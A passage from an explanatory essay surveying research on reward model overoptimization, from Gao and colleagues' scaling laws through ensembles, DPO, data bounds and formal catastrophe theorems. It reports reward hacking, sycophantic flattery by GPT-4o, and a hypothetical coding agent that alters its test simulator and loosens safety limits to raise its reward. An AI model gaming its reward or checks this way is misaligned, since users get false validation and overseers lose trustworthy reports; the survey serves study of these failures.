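The curves are smooth because they average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also printed the best-of-n answers to a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They used a small proxy with 12 million parameters to select the answers.

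| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused remarks about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

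The usual answer is a sponge, which was selected with best-of-10 but not with larger searches. The gold score then fell, but it recovered and ended at its highest value. A developer looking only at this prompt would not have seen the average pattern, and stopping where the average gold score peaked would not have given this prompt its highest score.

The wrong answers are also much less strange than the summaries from the 250-nat policy. Best-of-n can only select text the base policy has written, while reinforcement learning can change the policy until it routinely produces text the base policy would almost never write. These samples suggest that a modest fall in true reward can come from ordinary mistakes, and that the strange extremes in the classical argument appear only under much heavier optimization.

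### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

With the policy and the number of comparisons held fixed, the true reward peaked later and higher as the proxy grew, because β fell for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every proxy and only β changed. These smooth trends made it possible to estimate the peak for a given proxy size from the results for other sizes.

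In reinforcement learning, the distance to the peak depends exponentially on β, so a small change in β can move the peak a long way. In the invented example, reducing β by 10%, from 0.2 to 0.18, moves the reinforcement learning peak from 20 to 35 nats and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.07. The same reduction moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 7.7 nats. A small error in estimating β would therefore put the predicted stopping point for reinforcement learning far from the true one.

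More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. A proxy that guesses has an average penalty of log 2, or 0.693, on the measure described earlier. Repeated training on the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average penalty was 0.686. Four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

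Above the threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. But the coefficients followed a less clear trend with the amount of data than with proxy size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. The threshold might also be different for human comparisons, because the gold model's labels were always consistent, whereas the researchers in the summarization project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

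The researchers also tested whether a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimization. They expected equally accurate proxies to be equally robust, whether the accuracy came from size or from data. The results supported this only weakly. If it is true, developers could judge a proxy's robustness before optimizing against it.

The results for policy size bear on the classical prediction that failures get worse as systems become more capable. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores, which indicates how far a policy is exploiting the proxy's errors, was also almost the same. They had expected the larger policy to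 overoptimize faster. They got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

One explanation they offered is that optimization reweights what the base policy already does, so a larger policy starts from a better model of human-written answers but does not put more pressure on the proxy.

This is limited evidence against a simple link between a model's size and overoptimization. The experiments used only two policy sizes, and neither policy was capable by current standards. The policies were also compared after moving equally far from their starting points. The classical argument concerns systems that search more widely or discover new kinds of solutions, and a larger policy that has moved the same distance may have done neither.

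### Comparing methods and adding a KL penalty

The two optimization methods look more alike when plotted against proxy score instead of KL. For a given rise in proxy score, best-of-n at first gives more true reward, but reinforcement learning eventually reaches a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that people rated summaries from the two methods about equally at the same average proxy score, even though the reinforcement learning policy had moved further from the base policy.

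In these experiments, policies trained with different KL penalties followed the same curve of true reward against KL distance. A penalty keeps a policy near the answers on which developers trained the reward model, so it might be expected to increase the true reward at each distance, but a stronger penalty only made policies settle at an earlier point on the curve. Stopping an unpenalized run at that point would have given about the same true reward.

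The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance from the base policy, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen an improvement that did not appear in the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits each update, which indirectly slows movement away from the base policy. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

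If a penalty works like early stopping, it can prevent overoptimization only when developers choose its strength well. A penalty that is too weak lets the policy go past the peak in true reward, while one that is too strong stops it before it gets there.

### The predicted gain from retraining the proxy

Developers can also replace the proxy during training. Suppose they stop after covering part of the distance, collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of doing this in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The total true reward is then

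k × (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

This exceeds the result of a single run by β × d × log k. In the invented example, a single run to d = 4.5 reaches about 0.90. Four rounds covering the same total distance would add 0.2 × 4.5 × log 4, or 1.25, more than doubling the true reward. This is an estimate of the benefit of following Christiano and colleagues' advice to keep collecting comparisons.

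The prediction can't hold for every k, because with enough rounds the formula gives an arbitrarily large gain over the same distance. That would violate Mroueh's bound if the gold scores have no heavy tails. The gain grows this way because the formula's slope is infinite at the base policy, so many short rounds would each repeat the steepest part of the curve. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail below some minimum distance, and they left tests of repeated retraining to future work.

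### Linking the coefficients to Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues connected α to regressional Goodhart, in which noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy. In the experiments, the proxy rose roughly in proportion to d, and the α × d term in the best-of-n formula for the gold score also grows in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues interpreted the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart. For example, if the proxy rose by 1.5 points per unit of d and α were 1, a third of the proxy's gain would be noise. This part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores is the same in the retraining formula.

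The 2022 version of "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy's answers move away from those in the proxy's training comparisons. The fall in β for larger proxies would then mean that they score unfamiliar answers more accurately. The paper compares this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and says the β term leads to an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization.

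The version published in 2023 keeps the interpretation of α but omits that of β. The experiments rule out simple noise as the whole explanation, but they do not identify what caused the fall in true reward. To attribute the fall to unfamiliar answers, researchers would have to show that the proxy's errors grow as answers become less like its training data. A curve of average scores can't show this, and a two-term formula's good fit does not establish that two separate mechanisms produced the curve.

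### Limits of the simulated judge and the formulas

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that the gold model stands in for people but does not fully capture what they want. The experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model's choices and what people intend. That second gap also exists when human labelers are the judges, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. In one of OpenAI's earlier experiments with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

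The riddle is a small example of this gap. The gold model scored the pothole answer at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, so by that measure the largest search found the best answer, though most people would disagree.

The gold model and the proxies may also share errors, since all of them began as GPT-3 models. If a proxy and the gold model both overrate some kind of answer, the experiment records no loss. In the 2023 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues therefore describe the measured overoptimization as a lower bound, and warn that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Part of the greater robustness found in larger proxies could thus come from their closer resemblance to the gold model, and human judges would not necessarily see the same improvement.

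The main results all use InstructGPT's prompts, though Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves with WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. A later paper by other researchers, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model.

None of this covers adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues suggested that it might abruptly break the smooth trends. A formula fitted to weaker systems would not predict such a break.

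Even without manipulation, the formulas go beyond what the experiments measured. In both, the true reward falls without limit as d increases, which is the basis for the paper's remark about unbounded loss. This can't be literally true for best-of-n, because a language model with a length limit can write only finitely many answers, and the gold model gives each one a finite score. As n grows, best-of-n settles on the answer with the highest proxy score, so the true reward approaches that answer's gold score.

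The KL divergence between best-of-n and the base policy also has a limit. The analysis by Beirami and colleagues implies that it can't exceed the negative logarithm of the top answer's probability under the base policy. If the base policy gives that answer once in a million draws, the limit is 13.8 nats, so on that prompt best-of-n can't reach the 25 nats at which the gain disappeared in the invented example.

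The parabola describes the average true reward over the range that Gao and colleagues tested, and its fall toward minus infinity is an extrapolation. The true reward at the end of the search depends on the answer that the proxy scores highest. That answer could be a harmless mistake or something much worse, and 60,000 draws are too few to find out which.

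## What later experiments found about the shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues established the rise and fall of the true reward with one family of OpenAI models and a simulated judge. Other researchers have since varied the models, the judges and the way the policy learns. They found the same shape in many experiments, but in others the true reward kept rising, fell from the start or barely moved while the proxy reward rose.

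### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and train the policy itself on people's comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the exact solution to RLHF with a KL penalty, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(q/p) + a constant for each prompt

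where p is the answer's probability under the base policy and q its probability under the trained one. The constant cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices. With β = 1, a policy that has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B in effect predicts that people prefer A 80% of the time.

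DPO has no separate score to exploit, and the policy generates no new answers during training, so it might seem immune to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which penalize wrong predictions differently. The researchers trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β to let the policies move different distances from the base policy. The language model GPT-4 acted as the true judge and compared the policies' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

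With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with weak penalties often did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The decline therefore began before they had trained on any comparison twice, so repetition did not cause it.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in d, the square root of KL, fitted the win rates about as well as the formula. These results support a hump-shaped curve in d but don't favor the logarithm in the formula over the simpler best-of-n version.

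The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or none with IPO. This doesn't clearly contradict the classical prediction that failures get worse with capability, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger model is therefore both a better proxy and a more capable policy. Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies help and that policy size makes little difference, which would produce the same pattern.

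DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for long answers in its training data, so the researchers also tried adding a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. Length was evidently not the only feature the policy could exploit. This agrees with the classical prediction about patches, although the experiment did not identify what the policy exploited instead.

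Developers could not have spotted the trouble from the usual training statistics either. Among models of the same size, a policy's accuracy in predicting people's choices had no visible relationship to the quality of its summaries.

The decline may occur because comparisons leave most answers unconstrained, which allows training to shift probability to unfamiliar ones. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with C. If the base policy gives A and B equal probability, a policy that gives them 50% each gets the same lowest possible penalty as one that gives C nearly all the probability and splits the rest equally between A and B. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data. The researchers demonstrated the mechanism only in this toy task.

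### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one should score poorly with the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup like Gao and colleagues'. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 1.4 billion, and their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments they also reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

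They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a constant λ times the variance. Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 1, while four give answer B 0.5 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 4.5. B has the higher mean, 1.3 to 1. A has the higher lowest score, 1 to 0.5, and also scores higher when the variance is subtracted with λ = 0.5, 1 to 0.02.

With best-of-n and proxies of 44 million parameters, the gold score did not decline with either of the two cautious rules, but it did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the average for a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The tests went up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, which took about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips for 1,000 prompts. A decline could still begin beyond that point.

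Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and the cautious rules then only reduced the fall in gold score. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to these rules prevented the fall without a notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the fall, and this stronger penalty noticeably lowered the final gold score.

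Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization but do not eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same data can disagree so much that optimizing against one does not improve the score from another. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on a large body of text) than when only the later reward training differed. Policies still exploited flaws that every member shared, which combining the scores did not correct.

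*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the optimized policy approaches the one that maximizes the members' average reward. That average equals the true reward if the members' errors cancel, but if every member overrates long answers, the average does too, and adding members doesn't help. Coste and colleagues used ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, the kind that Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective.

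### How much optimization the data can support

Developers can also improve a proxy by collecting more comparisons. Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the improvement, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by three researchers at MIT, supplies one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument behind it treats alignment as choosing the best answer from a list. Suppose the possible answers have independent true rewards, normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so a policy that picks one can expect only the average reward. Even with perfect use of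 the data, the best a policy can do is pick the highest-reward answer among those 2pM or so. The highest of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ × √(2 log m) in expectation, which is where the logarithm comes from.

The KL budget imposes the other limit, σ × √(2K), which is Mroueh's bound. Since both apply,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The researchers also proved that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which ranks them completely with at most M comparisons. For each prompt, the policy returns the best of as many relevant ranked answers as the KL budget allows. Because the logarithm of √M is half that of M, this guarantee falls short of the ceiling by a factor of up to about √2 when M and K are large. If the labels are noisy, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win still gives a gain that grows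 at the same rate.

Developers should therefore increase the budget K in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one can let the proxy score keep rising after the comparisons no longer support gains in true reward. Because developers don't know p, they can use the theory to decide how fast to raise the budget but not where to set it. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws.

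To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. They repeated the analysis with tilting, which reweights a fixed pool of answers by the exponential of their proxy scores. This approximates the optimal policy for RLHF with a KL penalty.

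The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gold score that a straight line in √log M accounts for. In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference.

| Labels | Proxy size | R², best-of-n | R², tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Noiseless | 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Noiseless | 4 billion | 0.972 | 0.970 |
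| Noisy | 0.6 billion | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Noisy | 1.7 billion | 0.963 | 0.953 |

The fit is close in every row, though each line is based on only ten proxies. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse, with R² values of 0.57 and 0.80 respectively for the smallest proxy under noiseless best-of-n. Plain log M fitted about as well as its square root for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy, but tests on the larger proxies with noiseless labels favored the square root of log M.

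In either version, the gain from more data grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. Another 40% rise would take about 60 billion comparisons. The measured gain need not grow in exactly the same proportion, because the fitted line has its own intercept.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They also needed the gold scores to find each peak, and they did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or ask people to judge the answers.

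The theorem sets a ceiling on the true reward but doesn't explain why the true reward falls. The proof that a policy can approach the ceiling uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons. If the comparisons provide no information about an answer, it gets an average score. With this proxy, every policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward, so a policy can't raise one while lowering the other. A shortage of data alone only limits the gain. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must score some answers higher than the evidence warrants, as a neural network may do when it extrapolates.

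### Four possible shapes

The shape of the curve also depends on which answers the proxy overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyzed this for best-of-n and similar methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They place all answers on a line by proxy score, from the worst at 0 to the best at 1, as in the derivation of the KL formula for best-of-n. If t(u) is the average true reward of answers at position u, the true reward of best-of-n is the average of t(u) with weights n × u^(n−1), which shift toward the top of the line as n increases. The curve of true reward against n therefore shows, in smoothed form, how true reward changes as one moves up the proxy's ranking.

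Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes by whether t(u) rises or falls at the bottom and at the top of the ranking. The table gives an example of each. The reward-hacking example, which is theirs, uses t(u) proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), so the best answers are at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy's ranking and the top answer is worthless. The other rows use t(u) = u, its reverse 1 − u, and the reverse of the hacking example.

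| Regime | True reward, n = 1 | n = 12 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reward hacking (rise, then fall) | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Reward grokking (fall, then rise) | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Immediate decline | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In the hacking example, the proxy ranks most answers correctly and makes mistakes only near the top of its ranking. A developer who tested it on random answers would find it fairly accurate, yet best-of-1,000 does much worse than no selection. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

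Their theorem is too strong in stating that the true reward can turn at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy's ranking are worth 1, those in the top 0.1% are also worth 1, and all others are worth 0. The true reward of best-of-n is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.07 at n = 30 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion does hold if t(u) turns at most once. That condition may be a fair approximation for averages over many prompts, but it can fail for single prompts, as in the riddle that Gao and colleagues printed, where the gold score fell and later recovered.

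Khalaf and colleagues also experimented with real reward models. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% of the labels reversed, and used them to select among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where the true reward rose and then fell, they could locate the peak, but only with scores from the gold model for a sample of answers. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to optimize at all.

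*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when several reward models chose among a language model's solutions. Because these problems have known answers, the decline can't be an artifact of a flawed gold model.

### A proxy that climbed while the true reward stayed flat

Optimizing some proxies brings no initial improvement in the true reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They wrote the proxy reward by hand rather than learning it from comparisons. It added up citations, legal jargon and length, with no term for correctness. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer) stayed near zero.

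The true reward stayed nearly flat even though the share of 320 test questions answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share with any usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. A right answer scored +1, a wrong answer −1 and a missing answer 0. The true reward was therefore 0.10 before training, with 50% right and 40% wrong, and 0.03 afterward, with about 7% right and 4% wrong. If missing answers had counted as wrong, it would have fallen from 0 to −0.86. The shape of the curve can therefore depend on how researchers score missing answers.

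The answers disappeared because the proxy rewarded length. The model had to finish within 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and give its answer in the last line, but the proxy's reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, and many probably ended before the model reached an answer. This closely resembles the theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, because space was limited, the proxy did not measure the answer, and optimization filled the space with what the proxy did measure.

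Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, which they could check by allowing longer responses. They trained it only once. When it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but that is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, its accuracy when it answered fell from 54% to 20%, based on only five answers. These samples are too small to show whether the model's legal reasoning improved or got worse.

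A score designed to detect the problem also failed. It used the same three features as the proxy to measure how lawyerly a response looked, and it rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1. Once nearly every response scored close to the maximum, the score could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

The true reward can also stay flat when the proxy is an AI judge. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a product whose developers optimized a language model's prompt. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary and raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23% to 80%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task.

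### What decides the shape

Let λ = 1/β measure the optimization pressure in RLHF with a KL penalty. As λ increases, the average true reward of the policy that training aims for changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the proxy over the answers that policy currently gives. More optimization therefore raises the average true reward if higher-scoring answers tend to be better and lowers it if they tend to be worse. Khalaf and colleagues derive a similar condition for a softened best-of-n, which usually but not always picks the highest-scoring answer.

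If the error is the proxy minus the true reward, the rate of change is

variance of the true reward + covariance of the true reward and the error

The first term is never negative, so an imperfect proxy doesn't by itself make the true reward fall. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so the true reward rises for as long as optimization continues. Errors that are independent of the true reward also leave the second term at zero, provided they are not heavy-tailed. The true reward falls only if the proxy overrates the worse answers by more than the better ones, and by enough to outweigh the real differences between them.

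This condition applies to the current policy's answers, which change during optimization. At first they are typical of the base policy. Later, more of them are answers that the proxy scores highest, and the worst overestimates are concentrated among these. A proxy can therefore have a positive covariance with the true reward at the start and a negative one later, which makes the true reward rise and then fall.

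Distance from the base policy matters less directly. Wahi points out that a policy can move a long way without harm if the proxy stays accurate in that direction, while a small move can do damage if the base policy already produces answers that exploit a flaw in the proxy. A formula in KL works when errors happen to grow steadily with distance, as they seem to have done on average in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

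Learned reward models usually start with a positive covariance with the true reward because developers train them on comparisons between answers similar to the base policy's. Early optimization stays close to those answers, so the true reward rises. The legal proxy had no such training. Sahoo and Shenk found that the correlation between its scores and the true reward stayed around zero, ending at −0.02, so there was no early gain for further training to undo.

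## The view that the measurements confirm the classical worry

Most of the learned proxies in these experiments were good guides to quality at first, but the true reward often fell once a policy had optimized them hard enough. To someone who accepts the classical argument, this is the predicted failure on a small scale. Gao and colleagues noted that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments had already produced curves very similar to theirs. Under both of the formulas Gao and colleagues fitted, the true reward eventually falls without limit as optimization increases.

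The missing floor is weak evidence, because it comes from extending the formulas far beyond the data. The rise and fall is stronger evidence, since it appeared with several kinds of models, judges and training methods. The classical writers also had a reason to expect early failures to be mild, so they don't need to explain why nothing worse has happened.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about trained systems

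Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, gives his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that people who rate an AI's outputs make systematic errors, so a model that learns their ratings faithfully will learn the errors too. He also argues that an AI that perfectly maximized the ratings would kill the raters, partly because deceiving or replacing them is another way to get high ratings.

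Yudkowsky's concern is the gap between the judge's ratings and what people want, which Gao and colleagues' experiments left out. He would expect disaster even from a reward model that copied the ratings perfectly, so someone who shares his view can take the experiments as evidence about a less serious problem.

The list also warns that some problems may not appear at safe levels of intelligence, or "may recur after being suppressed by a first patch." Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a possible example in *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Within three days, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to tell it to avoid flattery. The company later changed its training methods too and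 reported that its next major model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic replies in less than 6% of targeted tests, down from 14.5%.

The supplement cites reports that ChatGPT was still flattering users in August. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to eventually suppress most of the visible problem without fixing its cause, which in their view is that training gives an AI "brittle proxies of the goal." The episode is therefore a poor test of their view, because they could explain the result whether the flattery continues or stops. The supplement doesn't mention reward models or overoptimization curves, so it supports the confirmation view only by analogy.

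Another of Yudkowsky's claims makes the curves harder to use as confirmation. He argues that training an AI on a score, even an exact one, doesn't give it the goal of raising that score. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book similarly argues that developers can train the behavior they want, but that the AI may end up with a strange internal preference as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear goals that the AI acquires during training, which may differ from the proxy.

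### Why a small error might matter

In the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, two participants discuss whether flaws in human ratings would be catastrophic. One suggests that a flawed reward model would lose value only where it is wrong. The other replies that a reward model can be slightly off everywhere without causing disaster, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. An AI that gains new abilities will also face situations that nobody foresaw, and its reward model has to be roughly right in all of them.

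The questioner doubts that this is so hard, because a trillion examples of happy people might settle every property that matters, even if they left others open. An AI that learned from them might prefer simulated people to biological ones, which the questioner would accept, but it shouldn't produce people who act happy without being conscious. The other participant agrees that an AI would probably learn a humanlike concept of happiness, but expects training on ratings to direct the AI toward the rating process instead.

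A central question is therefore how much information a safe proxy needs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) answer it with a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their theorem is the most developed formal version of the confirmation view.

### Two baselines and a bound

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy and the true reward are "consequentialist" in the paper's sense, meaning they depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. An outcome can be a long history, such as every request, test and log entry in a coding agent's work.

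They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot running an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot maximizing a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images. The primordial value can be much lower than the contemporary value because it takes competence to do that much damage.

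Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. This could cause a severe blackout. A designer could forbid this strategy, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list.

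Their Theorem 1 gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain for performance to stay at or above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / A

D = T × log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))

T is the threshold. The baseline, b, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that such arbitrary optimization produces. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability b. A is attainability, the probability that an agent with full knowledge of the environment could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome.

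Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

and dividing by A gives 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

A simplified case shows where this number comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and outcomes are divided into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. To have about a 50% chance of a safe outcome, the designer needs a proxy whose highest-ranked outcome is safe in about half of the groups. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group. This is a precise version of the claim that a reward model has to be roughly right everywhere.

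The total is about as much text as a short novel. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so a designer relying on comparisons alone would need at least 2.3 million of them, about 26 times as many as Gao and colleagues used to train a proxy. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. Reward models also start from language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, much of which contains information about what people value. With these numbers, the theorem doesn't make a safe proxy impractical. But it gives only a minimum, and a proxy that meets it could still be unsafe.

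### What makes the requirement prohibitive

Marklund and colleagues get a much larger figure by making a further assumption about the size of D. They suggest that specifying one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the designer might need a contingency plan with millions or billions of safe outcomes. Having to specify millions of terabytes would indeed be prohibitive.

But D depends on how hard it is to find a safe outcome, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes fewer than seven bits, even if its full record fills a terabyte. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. This amounts to assuming that an outcome is acceptable only if trillions of details are all right. With a baseline term of 2^−100, roughly as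 if 100 yes-or-no details had to be right, the theorem would require only about 6 megabytes at the same attainability.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others. Learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would then reveal nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Under this assumption, a reward model couldn't generalize from one outcome to another, so it would be useful only for outcomes that people had specifically described.

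Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, Theorem 2, for outcomes that fall into known groups. Every outcome in a group has the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound then depends on the chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is.

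At the opposite extreme, suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7. Real environments presumably lie between these extremes. An agent may be very unlikely to be able to produce one exact sequence of log entries, but it has many ways to keep a power grid running.

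The dispute about a trillion examples of happiness therefore matters here too, and the theorem clarifies it without settling it. A safe proxy may need little information if a few broad concepts cover most of what people value and an agent can almost always find some outcome that satisfies them. It may need far more than anyone can supply if acceptable outcomes depend on many unrelated details.

### Goldilocks' Law

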